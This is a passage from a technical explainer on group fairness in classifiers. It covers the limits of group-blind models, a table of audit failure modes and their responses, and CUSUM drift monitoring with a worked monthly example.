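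A further obstacle for a group-blind classifier is that step 2 changes the predictions for one group's members, so the finished model has to check membership. The proof requires only that average predictions match average labels in every group, and that this also holds on new data. A blind classifier could meet these conditions if its features reveal enough. In the two-threshold example it can't, because 60% of A and 40% of B deserve a "yes", while any function of x has the same average in both groups.

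### Failures and their signs

Roy and colleagues warn that an audit may find no disparity for at least three reasons: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The table lists other failures a builder can look for.

| Failure | How it shows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The proven bound is empty for a small group | The bound is close to or above 100%. With a benchmark of 5% and ε = 0.01, Theorem 13 of Ahmadi and colleagues gives 124% for a group with a 1% share | Measure the group's loss on new examples and report the upper end of the interval |
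| Everyone's error rises | No group does better than under ERM on the same test examples | Keep the ERM classifier, or protect fewer or larger groups |
| The groups are too coarse | Mistakes cluster in one part of a group | Split the group and collect more examples from that part |
| Training used the wrong groups | The gap remains or grows after reweighting | Look for a shortcut that differs between the groups |
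| The population drifts after deployment | One group's error rises, perhaps while the average stays steady | Collect new labels, repeat the check and retrain if necessary |

Detecting drift requires regular checks with fresh labels. A common method, CUSUM, subtracts an allowed level from the error at each check and adds the result to a running total. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose a group's error is checked monthly and is normally 10%, the allowed level is 12%, and the threshold is 10 percentage points. If the error rises to 16%, the total grows by 4 points a month and passes the threshold in the third month.

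With only 50 labelled people a month, the standard error is 4.2 points, so chance alone can also set off the alarm. Roy and colleagues tested CUSUM on gaps between groups in synthetic patient data. False alarms and missed shifts depended much more on which simulated patients were in the sample than on the disease, and a threshold tuned on one set of patients did not work reliably on another. A hospital that copies another hospital's threshold should expect to adjust it.
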